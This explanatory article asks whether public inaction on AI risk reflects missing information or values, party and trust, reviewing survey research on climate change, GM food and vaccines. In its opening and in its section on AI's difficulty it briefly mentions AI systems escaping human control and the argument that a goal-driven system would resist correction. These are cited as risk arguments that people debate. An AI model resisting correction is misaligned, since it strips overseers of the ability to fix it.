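# Is Public Inaction on AI Risk a Lack of Information or a Matter of Values and Identity?

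## The two explanations and what each predicts

Public inaction on AI risk is the gap between the number of people who tell pollsters that artificial intelligence worries them and the much smaller number who do anything about it. The risks range from lost jobs and fraud to AI systems that escape human control. Researchers who study how people perceive risk have two main explanations for this gap. One is that people know too little, and would share the experts' concern and press for action if they had the facts. The other is that party, cultural values and trust determine how people interpret the facts they get. Both explanations grew out of earlier disputes over nuclear power, pollution, climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines, and most of the evidence for and against them still comes from those disputes.

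### Four things that inaction can mean

Americans' worry about AI is well documented. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Max Roser (2026) compared five recent surveys for the website Our World in Data and found that negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five. The wording did affect the results. When the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, offered a middle answer, 37% chose it, while 52% were "more concerned than excited" and 9% were more excited than concerned. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

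Those last two figures measure different things. The 73% measures concern, which is how serious or likely people say a risk is. The 86% measures policy support, which is whether people say they favour a rule or government measure. Someone can think a risk is grave but oppose regulation because they distrust the regulator, or can back safety standards because the standards sound sensible, without having worried about AI. People also differ in which risks concern them more. Among Quinnipiac's respondents, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing it.

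Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things a person cares about when choosing or acting. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war, according to Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). On election day, about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That leaves roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues combined, including AI.

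Action is what people do about an issue: voting on it, contacting officials, donating, protesting or changing their habits. Concern about AI has not obviously changed people's habits. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found high levels of concern alongside regular use, including for questions about health and household budgets. People can use AI and still want it regulated, just as many drivers favour speed limits. Political action needs someone to act through, and neither party is widely trusted on AI. In a September AP-NORC Center poll presented in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither party could do a good job.

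A shortage of any of the four would look like inaction from outside. By these numbers, concern and policy support are widespread among Americans, so the shortage is more likely to be in salience or action. Most of the older research, however, measured concern or policy support. A theory that explains why supporters of two parties differ in how worried they are might not explain why worried people in both parties don't act.

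### The information deficit model

The information deficit model is the view that people fail to share experts' concern or support a policy because they lack knowledge, so supplying it would change their minds. It has roots in the science-literacy surveys that American researchers, including the political scientist Jon Miller, were running by the early 1980s. These surveys measured science literacy with a test of basic scientific facts or methods. Large majorities in the United States and Europe did badly on questions such as whether the earth orbits the sun or whether electrons are smaller than atoms. In Britain, the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, published *The Public Understanding of Science* in 1985, which led to a standing committee on the subject and much effort by scientists to explain themselves. The hope was that a public that understood science better would also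 be friendlier to it. Critics who thought this hope naive came up with the label "deficit model".

The model combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that people who know more hold views closer to those of scientists, and the second is that giving people knowledge moves their views closer. The first could be true and the second false if, for instance, people who already like and trust science pay more attention to it.

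People who know more about science do tend to view it more positively, but the correlation is weak. Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (*Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, 2024) used a 2018 survey of 149,014 people in 144 countries and found that those with the most science knowledge had more positive attitudes to science in every country except Morocco. With age, income, schooling and other things held constant, a person one standard deviation higher in science literacy was about 0.16 of a standard deviation more positive. Their literacy measure was also limited, with items such as whether the respondent had ever heard of a vaccine. In the earlier studies they review on contested subjects, knowledge went with support in the population as a whole, but the link was zero or negative among groups such as conservatives and religious people.

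Even a test of knowledge can measure something other than knowledge. When the US National Science Foundation's survey asked whether humans evolved from other species, fewer than half of Americans gave the scientific answer. When the question began "according to the theory of evolution", 72% did. Many of those who answered "wrong" evidently knew what biologists think but would not give it as their own view.

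### Judging the messenger

In 1992 the British sociologist Brian Wynne, in *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, criticised the Royal Society's view using a case study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. In May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto their land. Scientists and ministers dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. Scientists expected the ban to last three weeks, but the government then extended it indefinitely. The forecast was wrong because the scientists had based their model on clay soils, which bind caesium. The Cumbrian hills have acid peat, where grass keeps absorbing the caesium and sheep keep eating it.

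The farmers knew things that the scientists did not. To find out whether a mineral called bentonite would bind the caesium, the scientists fenced sheep into treated plots. The farmers told them that sheep used to open hillside would lose condition behind fences and spoil the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later dropped the work for the reason the farmers had given. The farmers also considered the caesium alongside the history of the Sellafield nuclear complex a few miles away, where a reactor fire in 1957 had spread radioactivity over much the same ground amid official secrecy. Some farmers suspected that part of the contamination had been there all along.

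From more than 50 interviews, Wynne drew a list of criteria by which lay people judge science. They consider whether its predictions work, whether the scientists attend to what other people know and admit errors, whom the scientists work for, and what that institution's record is. Someone who disregards a scientific message may therefore have fully understood it and be reacting to the institution behind it. More information from the same institution would either do nothing for such a person or make things worse.

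How far the case generalises is debatable. The farmers had a livelihood at stake and a lifetime's knowledge of sheep, and the scientists were wrong, whereas many people distrust institutions that are right. The sociologist Harry Collins and his colleague Robert Evans revisited the case when they argued that this line of work tends to dissolve the boundary between experts and the public. They saw the farmers as experts on sheep, so they read the episode as scientists ignoring other specialists, not as a reason to treat the public at large as experts. Wynne (2008) replied that such critics had misunderstood his target, which was the habit of explaining public dissent by public ignorance.

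Farmers in the study who privately doubted the official account refused to say so to reporters, partly because they had relatives and neighbours who worked at Sellafield. Wynne remarked that an attitude survey might easily have recorded them as "don't know". They had both information and concern, but their ties to other people helped keep them quiet.

### Worldviews, groups and party cues

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), ten years before Wynne's paper, the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued more broadly that people come to see as dangerous the activities that threaten the kind of society they favour, and to overlook the dangers of activities that sustain it. Dan Kahan's *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* describes the theory using two dimensions. "Group" is how far a way of life expects people to depend on one another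 rather than fend for themselves. "Grid" is how far it assigns roles and goods by rank, sex, descent and similar traits rather than treating everyone as eligible for everything. Individualists should be dismissive of environmental dangers, because admitting them would lead to restrictions on commerce. Hierarchists should be dismissive too, because talk of such dangers implicitly criticises the people in charge. Egalitarians who value solidarity already regard industry as a source of unfairness and find it easy to believe that it also does harm.

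Testing this required a way to measure worldviews. Karl Dake, a student of Wildavsky's, built separate scales for hierarchy, egalitarianism and individualism out of existing survey items. Later users found that the items within a scale often correlated weakly, and that the same person could score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism, in which case the theory makes no prediction about them. Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his collaborators replaced Dake's scales with two continuous ones, hierarchy against egalitarianism and individualism against communitarianism. Respondents agree or disagree with statements such as "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives" or "Our society would be better off if the distribution of wealth was more equal", and their position on the two scales is their cultural worldview. Both scales are reliable in American samples, with a Cronbach's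 alpha (a measure of internal consistency with a maximum of 1) above 0.7.

A remaining problem is that several of the statements are already political opinions about government and markets. It is unsurprising that someone who calls regulation a waste of time also opposes a new regulation, so the scales are more informative about how dangerous people think something is than about which policies they support.

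In *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) proposed a psychological mechanism called identity-protective cognition, the tendency of people to judge evidence in ways that keep their beliefs in line with their group's. They tested the idea on a well-documented pattern in which white men fear many risks less than women and minorities do. In a study of 1,800 people, they found that worldview interacted with sex and race. They attributed the pattern to hierarchical and individualistic white men in particular, defending activities that matter to their standing.

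Party cues are a simpler explanation for the same sort of division. A party cue is a signal that a party or its leaders hold a certain position, and a busy person may treat it as a reasonable summary of what someone with their outlook ought to think. The two explanations make different predictions about a brand-new risk. If worldview causes the division, it should appear before politicians take positions, since individualists can see for themselves where talk of danger is heading. If party cues cause it, it should appear only after leaders have spoken. Trust overlaps with both explanations but is distinct from them, because on Wynne's account it comes from dealings with particular institutions, and members of opposing parties can share it or lack it alike. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which is too many to come from one party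 alone.

### Why it can be sensible to side with one's group

Kahan has argued that identity-protective cognition often makes sense for the individual, because one person's belief about a risk like climate change has almost no effect on that risk, while their friends' opinion of them affects their life a lot. He made the point about his 2012 climate survey, in which the most science-literate Americans were also the most divided by worldview.

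Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a voter's opinion has a one-in-ten-million chance of altering national policy on AI, and the right policy would be worth $10,000 to her. Holding the correct opinion is then worth a tenth of a cent to her. Being the odd one out at church or at work, on a subject people there feel strongly about, hurts her more in the first week than losing that amount. By contrast, the Cumbrian farmers could lose the year's lambs by being wrong about caesium, so one would expect them to care more about accuracy.

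The result changes if the voter also counts what the policy is worth to 300 million other people. At the same $10,000 each, the same tiny chance is worth $300,000, and accuracy easily outweighs friends' approval. So the argument holds only if people count just their own gain or, more plausibly, never do the calculation and feel their friends' disapproval more vividly than a diluted share in a national decision. It also requires the group to have a settled view, because worrying about AI brings no disapproval if nobody in a person's circle thinks it disloyal. That may currently be the case for human control of AI, since the AP-NORC poll found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans called it an important priority for government.

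### The two explanations as a formula

A regression equation, the usual tool of survey researchers here, lets both explanations appear as special cases of one expression:

concern = a + b·K + c·G + d·K·G

K is a person's knowledge, for example the number of right answers on a ten-question test. G is +1 for people whose group leans towards taking the risk seriously and −1 for people whose group leans the other way. Concern runs from 0 to 100. In the model, a sets the general level of concern, b is the effect of one more right answer averaged over the two groups, c is the effect of the group alone, and d lets the effect of knowledge depend on the group. One more right answer therefore changes concern by b + d in the first group and by b − d in the second, and the gap between the groups at any level of knowledge is 2(c + d·K).

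All the numbers in the table are invented. For example, in the third row, a member of the +1 group with 8 right answers has a concern of 50 + 0 + 3 + 2 × 8 = 69.

| Invented case | a | b | c | d | Concern at K = 2 (G = +1 / −1) | Concern at K = 8 (G = +1 / −1) | Gap at K = 2, then K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge raises everyone's concern | 30 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 38 / 38 | 62 / 62 | 0, 0 |
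| Only the group matters | 50 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 65 / 35 | 65 / 35 | 30, 30 |
| Knowledge widens the gap | 50 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 57 / 43 | 69 / 31 | 14, 38 |
| A mixture | 30 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 41 / 31 | 65 / 43 | 10, 22 |

With two groups of equal size, average concern in the third case is 50 at every level of knowledge. A researcher who left G out would report that knowledge has no effect, although it has a considerable effect in each group, in opposite directions. In the mixture, both groups become more concerned as knowledge rises, roughly as the deficit model predicts, even though the gap between them more than doubles. A researcher who looked only at the gap could make the opposite mistake and attribute too much to identity. Knowledge lowers concern in the reluctant group only when d is larger than b. A widening gap is therefore weaker evidence against supplying facts than many accounts of polarisation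 suggest, and the direction of the line within each group is a better test.

### Predictions for experiments and for polls

Survey coefficients are correlations, and concern may lead people to learn about a risk as easily as learning leads to concern. An experiment avoids this problem by giving facts to a random half of the participants. Suppose the facts raise K by three points. In the first invented case, concern rises by 12 points in both groups. In the second, it doesn't change. In the third, it rises by 6 in one group and falls by 6 in the other, and in the mixture it rises by 12 in one and 6 in the other. No change in concern is ambiguous unless the experimenter also checks that participants learned something, because it could mean either that they didn't absorb the facts or that the facts didn't affect their concern.

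Testing the role of trust or party cues requires other experiments. If trust is the deciding factor, the same facts should persuade people when they come from one source but not another. If party cues are the deciding factor, support for the same proposal should change when the experimenter changes the politician's name on it.

Under the deficit model, concern should rise over time in all groups as news coverage and schooling spread knowledge, while the party gap (the percentage-point difference between the shares of two parties' supporters who give the same answer) should stay the same or shrink. Under the identity account, c can change. It may be near zero while a subject is obscure and grow once a party takes it up, opening a gap while average concern hardly moves. Where d is positive, more coverage widens the gap further.

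Concern about AI already differs by party in 2026. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious, a 24-point gap between the parties. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI is developing too quickly, a 22-point gap, but still a majority of both parties. In the formula's terms, c is well above zero, and a is high enough that even the less worried party is mostly worried. A single poll cannot show whether c is rising or falling, or whether d differs from zero.

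### Why AI is a harder case

K has a fairly clear meaning for climate change, but for AI it can mean at least three things. It can mean understanding how AI works, for example that a chatbot is a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce likely continuations. It can also mean experience of using AI, or awareness of the arguments about its risks, such as the argument that a capable system pursuing a badly chosen goal would resist correction. A person can have one of these without another, so someone who plans the household budget with a chatbot every week may never have come across the argument about resisting correction.

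There is no reason to expect all three to affect concern in the same direction. Suppose (invented numbers again) that each step up in use lowers concern by 3 points, each step up in awareness of the arguments raises it by 3, and people tend to gain both together. A survey that asked only "How much do you know about AI?" would then find no relation between knowledge and concern. Another problem with that question is that people are rating themselves. Sturgis and colleagues found that tested and self-rated science knowledge each had its own link with attitudes, and treated the two as distinct though overlapping. Daily users of AI may well rate themselves as knowledgeable just because they use it.

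A deeper problem with the deficit model is that its definition refers to "experts", and experts disagree about AI. In 1985 the Royal Society was largely worried about a public more fearful than scientists thought it should be, so more knowledge was supposed to reduce concern. On climate change, scientists are the worried ones, so more knowledge is supposed to increase concern. In both cases the experts broadly agree, so b has an expected sign. AI experts as a group have been more optimistic about the technology than the public, but they are divided on its dangers. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for the work on neural networks behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, while LeCun has publicly dismissed such fears, so a person who learned everything the three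 know would still have to decide whom to believe.

Learning that experts disagree about AI risk could raise or lower a person's concern. Some readers will reason that the matter is urgent because even some of the field's founders fear extinction, and others that there is nothing yet to act on because the experts cannot agree. The disagreement leaves more room for values and trust to decide what people think than there is with climate change, though it also means that political parties have no scientific consensus to define themselves against. It also limits what an experiment can prove. If researchers give participants Hinton's arguments and concern rises, they have shown that the arguments are persuasive but not that the participants had been ignorant, since LeCun's arguments might have moved the same people just as far the other way.

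## Surveys on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines

Experts disagree about AI, but scientists broadly agree that humans are warming the climate, that the genetically modified (GM) foods on sale are as safe to eat as conventional ones, and that the benefits of vaccines far outweigh their risks. On these subjects, researchers can check whether people who know more hold views closer to scientists', and whether that pattern depends on party or worldview. If the deficit model is right, people who know more should be more concerned about the climate and less concerned about GM food and vaccines.

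### Science knowledge and attitudes in general

*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) pooled 193 national surveys from 40 countries, nearly all from between 1989 and 2004. The researchers used the raw data instead of published results so they could apply the same controls to every survey and avoid the bias caused by journals preferring striking findings. Most of the surveys included a true-or-false quiz on general science, for instance on whether lasers work by focusing sound waves. Others tested biology, for instance by asking whether ordinary tomatoes contain genes. The researchers made 499 estimates of how closely quiz scores were related to attitudes among people of the same age, sex and education.

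The average estimate was 0.08, meaning that someone whose knowledge was one standard deviation above the mean was 0.08 of a standard deviation more favourable to science than average. Knowledge therefore accounted for less than 1% of the differences in attitude between people. The link is small but robust. Adding 200 imaginary results of exactly zero lowered the average to just 0.05, and differences between countries accounted for only about 10% of the variation in the estimates.

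The subject mattered much more. The link between general scientific knowledge and general attitudes to science was 0.14, but the link with attitudes to GM food was close to zero. When the quiz was about biology, the link with GM food attitudes rose to about 0.07, going by the model's coefficients, so people who know more biology appear to be slightly less hostile to GM food.

For environmental science, the link with general knowledge was slightly negative. This doesn't mean that knowledgeable people worried less about the environment. One of the items was whether modern science would solve environmental problems with little change to people's way of life, and a well-informed person could easily disagree because they are worried.

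The global survey that Sturgis and colleagues analysed included poor countries that the earlier surveys had missed. Its coefficient of about 0.16 is close to the earlier 0.14, although the questions and most of the countries were different. Controlling for age, income, schooling and similar factors weakened the link with self-rated knowledge more than the link with tested knowledge. The United States had the highest share of people who said they knew a lot about science, at 22%, compared with 1% in Myanmar.

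Both teams had to rely on short, crude quizzes, and crude measurement shrinks correlations. If the quiz and the attitude scale each had a reliability of 0.6, where 1 means no random error, an observed correlation of 0.14 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.14 / 0.6 = 0.23, which is still modest. General attitudes to science are also an easy case for the deficit model, because few people would lose friends over whether they think science makes life more comfortable.

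### Climate change

Climate change is the standard example for the identity account, largely because of one survey. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) asked a representative sample of 1,540 US adults how much risk climate change poses to human health, safety or prosperity, from 0 (no risk) to 10 (extreme risk). The average answer was 5.7. They also tested respondents' science literacy with the National Science Foundation's quiz on basic physics and biology, and their numeracy, the ability to understand and reason with numbers, with 14 mathematical problems.

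People who scored higher on science literacy and numeracy were very slightly less concerned about climate change. Concern had a correlation of −0.05 with science literacy and −0.09 with numeracy. If people underrated climate change because they knew little science or reasoned poorly with numbers, the high scorers should have been the most concerned. In a post for the Cultural Cognition Project, his research group, Kahan reported that less concerned people got 12.6 of 22 questions right on average, and more concerned people got 12.3.

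Worldview made far more difference. Hierarchical individualists, who were in the top half of both the hierarchy and the individualism scales, gave climate change an average risk score of 3.15. Egalitarian communitarians, who were in the bottom half of both, gave it 7.4. As combined scores for science literacy and numeracy rose, concern rose among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell among hierarchical individualists (−0.12), so the two groups were furthest apart among respondents with the highest scores.

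These slopes are small compared with the 4.25-point gap between the two groups' averages. Answers in the whole sample had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so a correlation of −0.12 means that a hierarchical individualist who scores one standard deviation higher on the tests is about 0.4 points less concerned. An egalitarian communitarian who scores one standard deviation higher is about 0.3 points more concerned. By this rough calculation, the gap is 3.6 points among people one standard deviation below average in knowledge and 4.9 points among people one standard deviation above it. If knowledge had no effect in either group, the gap among the high scorers would still be about six-sevenths as large.

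In the regression formula, c (the effect of the group) is large, d (how much the effect of knowledge differs between the two groups) is small, and b (the average effect of knowledge) is about zero. The survey is therefore strong evidence that general scientific knowledge does not close the divide on climate change, but much weaker evidence that it causes the divide. Kahan similarly wrote in his post that science literacy does not itself cause the conflict, and he blamed the "antagonistic cultural meanings" that the subject had acquired.

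The two groups' views of climate risk were also further apart than party and ideology alone predicted for conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats. Yet the average member of each group was an independent, one leaning Republican and slightly conservative, the other leaning Democratic and slightly liberal. One reason for the wider gap may be that several of the worldview statements are themselves opinions about regulation, which a party label reflects less well.

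Kahan and his co-authors concluded that skilled reasoners use their skill to find evidence for their group's position and explain away evidence against it. They called this interpretation provisional and asked for experiments to test it. They also acknowledged other obstacles to public engagement with climate science, including a lack of trust in communicators.

Another limitation is that the quiz did not cover the climate, so the survey left open whether knowledge of climate change itself works differently. The evidence on this is thin and inconsistent. In *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food*, people who knew more about global warming were less likely to agree that humans cause it, and the reason was unclear. People who thought they knew more were more likely to agree.

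### Where education widens the divide

Climate change may be an unusual subject. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, compared it with stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution, nanotechnology and GM food, using the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey of US adults. They measured education by a person's highest qualification, whether they had taken science at both school and college, and their score out of 11 on a quiz.

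On stem cells, the Big Bang and evolution, liberals and conservatives with more education were further apart than those with less. On climate change, the gap was wider among people who had taken more science courses or scored higher on a science quiz, but it did not reliably widen with general education. Scores on a short quiz about the polar regions, the survey's closest measure of climate knowledge, were unrelated to the size of the political divide. The climate results come from only 141 people, who were asked to assume that warming was happening and say how much it concerned them, so they could not say that they doubted it.

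On GM food and nanotechnology, by contrast, more educated people were no more divided by politics or religion than less educated people were. Views on GM food were unrelated to politics or religion.

Drummond and Fischhoff offered several possible reasons why more educated people are more divided. They may be better at defending what they want to believe, as Kahan thinks, or education may increase people's confidence faster than their knowledge. More tentatively, they also suggested that educated people are more likely to know which side their party or church has taken. A conservative who never follows the news doesn't know the conservative position on stem cells, so he can't adopt it. This last explanation doesn't require biased reasoning, only that parties give cues and people notice them. It would also account for the GM food result, since neither party had given its supporters a position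 on that issue.

In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres argued that researchers had been generalising from a few notorious subjects. They asked two samples of Americans, of 691 and 1,018 people, about 17 statements that a separate group had judged politically divisive, including statements about vaccines, nuclear power, homeopathy and detox treatments. Only two statements, on global warming and biological sex, had a correlation above 0.2 with party or ideology in both samples. Of everything they measured, scores on a 12-question basic science quiz most consistently predicted agreement with the scientific view.

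They also built a reasoning score from three tests. One used problems like the bat-and-ball problem, another asked people how willing they were to change their minds in response to evidence, and the third measured how readily they found randomly generated sentences profound (doing so lowered the score). The table gives Pennycook and colleagues' correlations for climate change, GM food and vaccines, with the smaller sample first. A positive number means that people with more of the quality named at the top of the column were more likely to accept the scientific view.

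| Scientific view | Leaning Republican | Basic science quiz | Reasoning score, Democrats | Reasoning score, Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On global warming | −0.45, −0.27 | 0.05, 0.15 | 0.30, 0.40 | −0.04, −0.16 |
| That GM food is safe | 0.03, −0.01 | 0.23, 0.18 | 0.35, 0.31 | 0.23, 0.33 |
| That vaccines are safe | −0.12, −0.18 | 0.21, 0.25 | 0.37, 0.46 | 0.31, 0.48 |

The results for GM food and vaccines are roughly what the deficit model predicts. Among both Democrats and Republicans, people who know more science or reason better are closer to scientists' views. For global warming, party matters more than scores on the science quiz, and good reasoning goes with acceptance only among Democrats. Republicans who reasoned well were clearly more sceptical in the larger sample, but in the smaller one their reasoning was unrelated to their views.

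Across the 17 statements, two parties and two samples, there were 68 such correlations with the reasoning score, of which 40 were positive, 22 were indistinguishable from zero and 6 were negative. This counts against a general rule that clever people drift towards their party's line. It is weaker evidence about subjects the parties fight over, because the result depends on which statements are in the list. Neither party has a policy on detox treatments, so it isn't surprising that party doesn't predict belief in them. The researchers also noted that they had not measured how closely people follow politics, and those who follow it closely are the most likely to know their party's position.

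The reasoning score also only partly measures ability. Agreeing that beliefs should change with the evidence expresses a value, and people who hold that value are presumably more inclined to accept what scientists say. That may help explain why the score's correlations are so much larger than those in Kahan's survey. The larger sample also included many people who failed an attention check, although the researchers found that excluding them barely changed the correlations.

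The two papers have different emphases but are compatible. In Drummond and Fischhoff's data, more educated people were more divided only on subjects that had already become part of a political or religious conflict. In Pennycook's data, good reasoners held opposing views mainly on global warming, evolution and the Big Bang.

### What opponents of GM food know, and what they think they know

Of these subjects, GM food is the best case for the deficit model, because scientists and the public disagree widely about it and people's views depend little on political party. A Pew survey found that 88% of scientists but only 37% of the American public thought GM food was safe to eat, the largest gap on any subject in the survey. Even on GM food, tested knowledge explains only a small part of people's opinions, which led some researchers to study how much people believe they know.

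Fernbach, Light and colleagues, in *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least* (2019), surveyed about 500 American adults, more than 90% of whom reported at least some opposition to GM food. Participants rated their opposition and concern from 1 to 7, rated their own understanding of GM food, and then took a quiz of 15 true-or-false statements about science, a third of them about genetics. They also said how sure they were of each answer. A confident correct answer scored 3 points and a confident wrong one scored −3, so totals could run from −45 to 45.

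Each one-step increase in opposition to genetically modified food was associated with a quiz score 1.35 points lower and a self-rating of understanding 0.26 points higher. Between no opposition and extreme opposition, that adds up to about 8 fewer points on the quiz and about 1.6 more on the self-rating. Among the most extreme opponents, the people who scored lowest on the quiz tended to rate their understanding highest. The pattern held when the researchers counted only the genetics questions and when they controlled for education. They also found it for gene therapy, a medical use of the same technology.

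In a second study they surveyed the United States, France and Germany. Self-rated knowledge rose with opposition in all three countries, but tested knowledge clearly fell with opposition only in the United States. A 2005 European survey suggests that the French and German samples were too small to show the same pattern, because the strongest opponents knew significantly less in 20 of its 25 countries.

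The quiz was a fair test of knowledge relevant to the main reason most opponents gave. When Fernbach's team asked opponents for that reason in a further study, 73% said food safety or health, and extreme opponents were more likely than moderate ones to say so. Some opponents might still know a lot about something the quiz left out, such as seed patents or weedkillers, and be indifferent to genetics. Wynne's sheep farmers, similarly, would have done badly on a physics quiz. A person can also doubt a food's safety because they distrust the company that tested it.

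Fernbach's team asked a parallel group of about 500 people the same questions about climate change and found no significant link between opposition to the scientific view and either tested or self-rated knowledge. Conservatives were much further from scientists' views than liberals (4.22 versus 1.92 on a seven-point scale). In *Knowledge Overconfidence is Associated with Anti-Consensus Views on Controversial Scientific Issues* (2022), Light, Fernbach and colleagues looked at seven issues on which scientists largely agree, and reported that the strongest opponents of the scientific view had the lowest tested knowledge but rated their own knowledge highest. Since the earlier study found no such pattern on climate change, the pooled result may hide differences between issues.

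Other surveys seem to contradict this. In *Examining the Gap*, people who thought they knew a lot were more likely to accept that GM food is safe, and in the global survey people who rated their knowledge higher had more positive attitudes to science. A British survey, *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, suggests how all of these results could be right. Adults with strongly positive and strongly negative attitudes to genetics both believed they understood the science well, but only the strongly positive ones did. Self-rated knowledge is therefore high at both ends and lower in the middle. A straight line fitted to such a curve slopes towards the end with more people, so on a subject like GM food, with far more opponents than enthusiasts, it may well slope towards opposition.

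In *The influence of consumers’ knowledge on their responses to genetically modified foods*, the South Korean researchers Hwang and Nam (2020) found that people with more education and income, and those who had seen more negative information about GM food, were more likely to overestimate what they knew. This suggests that overconfidence is not simply a lack of schooling. Those who overestimated their knowledge saw more risk and less benefit in GM food and were less willing to buy it. *How does Information Exposure Affect Public Attitudes Toward GMO in China?* found that belief in conspiracy theories was associated with opposition to developing GM crops, especially among people who rated their own knowledge highly. Self-rated knowledge did not significantly change the link between conspiracy beliefs and attitudes to eating GM food.

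These findings support part of the deficit model, though they make its remedy look harder. The strongest opponents do know less, but they don't feel they lack knowledge, so they have no reason to look for more. Fernbach's three-country study measured opposition by averaging answers to twelve questions about buying GM food, regulating it and taking part in active opposition such as a demonstration. Because the answers were averaged, the results can't show which of these went with low knowledge. Still, nothing here suggests that people need to know much about a technology before they are willing to act against it.

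### Vaccines before and after COVID-19

Public opinion on vaccines resembles opinion on both climate change and GM food. In the Pennycook samples, Republicans were only slightly less likely than Democrats to accept that vaccines are safe. Knowing how science works, such as the difference between a theory and a hypothesis, predicted acceptance more strongly than party did, with correlations of 0.29 and 0.39.

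Party differences were clearer when surveys asked whom people trusted. Drummond and Fischhoff describe a 2015 study by Hamilton, Hartter and Saito in which liberals were more likely than conservatives to trust scientists for information about vaccines, and the difference grew with education, as it did for climate change. So before the pandemic, many American conservatives accepted vaccines while trusting scientists less than liberals did. That combination is stable as long as they are not asked to rely on scientists' word about a new vaccine.

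COVID-19 led governments to do that. Light's team also found overconfidence among opponents of masks, social distancing and the new vaccines.

The pandemic was also a natural test of what happens when almost everyone hears a lot of science at once. *Both trust in, and polarization of trust in, relevant sciences have increased* (Radrizzani, Fonseca and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of more than 2,000 British adults in June 2021, several months after the first vaccines arrived. Since the start of the pandemic, 33% had come to trust scientists more, 7% trusted them less and 60% had not changed. To check that people weren't just expressing general goodwill towards science, the researchers also asked about geologists, who had no part in the response, and 90% reported no change. They then asked half the sample about drug companies "e.g. Pfizer", which made a vaccine, and the other half about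 drug companies "e.g. GlaxoSmithKline", which was not in the vaccine news. The results linked the gain in trust to the companies and scientists involved in the response.

Some people came to trust scientists more during the pandemic and others less. Those who had trusted scientists little beforehand were more likely to say they now trusted them even less. Only age and earlier trust predicted how a person's trust changed, while education, religion, sex and political attitudes did not. People whose trust had grown were more likely to be vaccinated already or willing to be.

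If those reports are accurate, people exposed to the same large amount of information diverged according to how much they had trusted scientists beforehand, much as the identity account predicts for worldview. But the researchers asked people in 2021 to recall what they had thought before the pandemic, and someone who had become angry with scientists by then might well misremember having always been suspicious. Such errors would produce the same pattern without any real divergence. The lack of a political effect may also be specific to Britain, as American opinion on vaccines split much more sharply by party over the same years.

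### Which way the cause runs

All the links between knowledge and opinion in these surveys are correlations. Liking science may lead people to learn about it, which Sturgis and his colleagues think is plausible. Trust may instead produce both the knowledge and the liking, since people who trust scientists are more likely to read what they write and to believe it.

Trust could account for the whole correlation between knowledge and attitudes in the pooled surveys without being strongly related to either. If, hypothetically, trust had a correlation of 0.3 with each, and knowledge had no effect on attitudes, knowledge and attitudes would still have a correlation of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, slightly more than the 0.08 that Allum and colleagues found. They held age, sex and education constant, but this would remove the correlation due to trust only to the extent that trust varies with those factors.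 They were careful not to draw any causal conclusion.

A survey that also measures trust can partly separate it from knowledge. Drummond and Fischhoff asked whether people had a great deal of confidence, only some, or hardly any in those running the scientific community. People with more confidence were more likely to accept the scientific view on all five subjects where the researchers could include confidence in the same model as knowledge. On climate change, they could only compute a simple correlation between confidence and acceptance, which was 0.14. With trust held constant, quiz scores still predicted acceptance of evolution, the Big Bang and the scientific view of nanotechnology, so trust, at least as this question measured it, does not account for the whole link between knowledge and acceptance.

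One step up in trust raised the odds of being willing to eat GM food by about half, as much as answering nearly five more quiz questions correctly. But trust could rise by only two steps, while quiz scores ran from 0 to 11, so going from the bottom to the top of either scale made about the same difference. The knowledge effect was less certain, because it did not meet Drummond and Fischhoff's strict standard for statistical significance.

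A 2001 study of biotechnology by the American researcher Susanna Priest found a similar pattern. Allum's team cite it because people who knew more genetics were more supportive of biotechnology even after she controlled for trust in institutions. Drummond and Fischhoff cite it because trust mattered more than knowledge, which is compatible with the first finding.

Trust may in turn result from what people already think. A conservative who hears climate scientists call for new regulations may come to trust them less, and a person who has always eaten GM food without harm may trust the scientists who call it safe. In the first case, a researcher who holds trust constant removes part of the effect of politics and so underestimates it. In Drummond and Fischhoff's data, though, the effect of trust was no stronger among liberals than among conservatives, or among educated people than among others.

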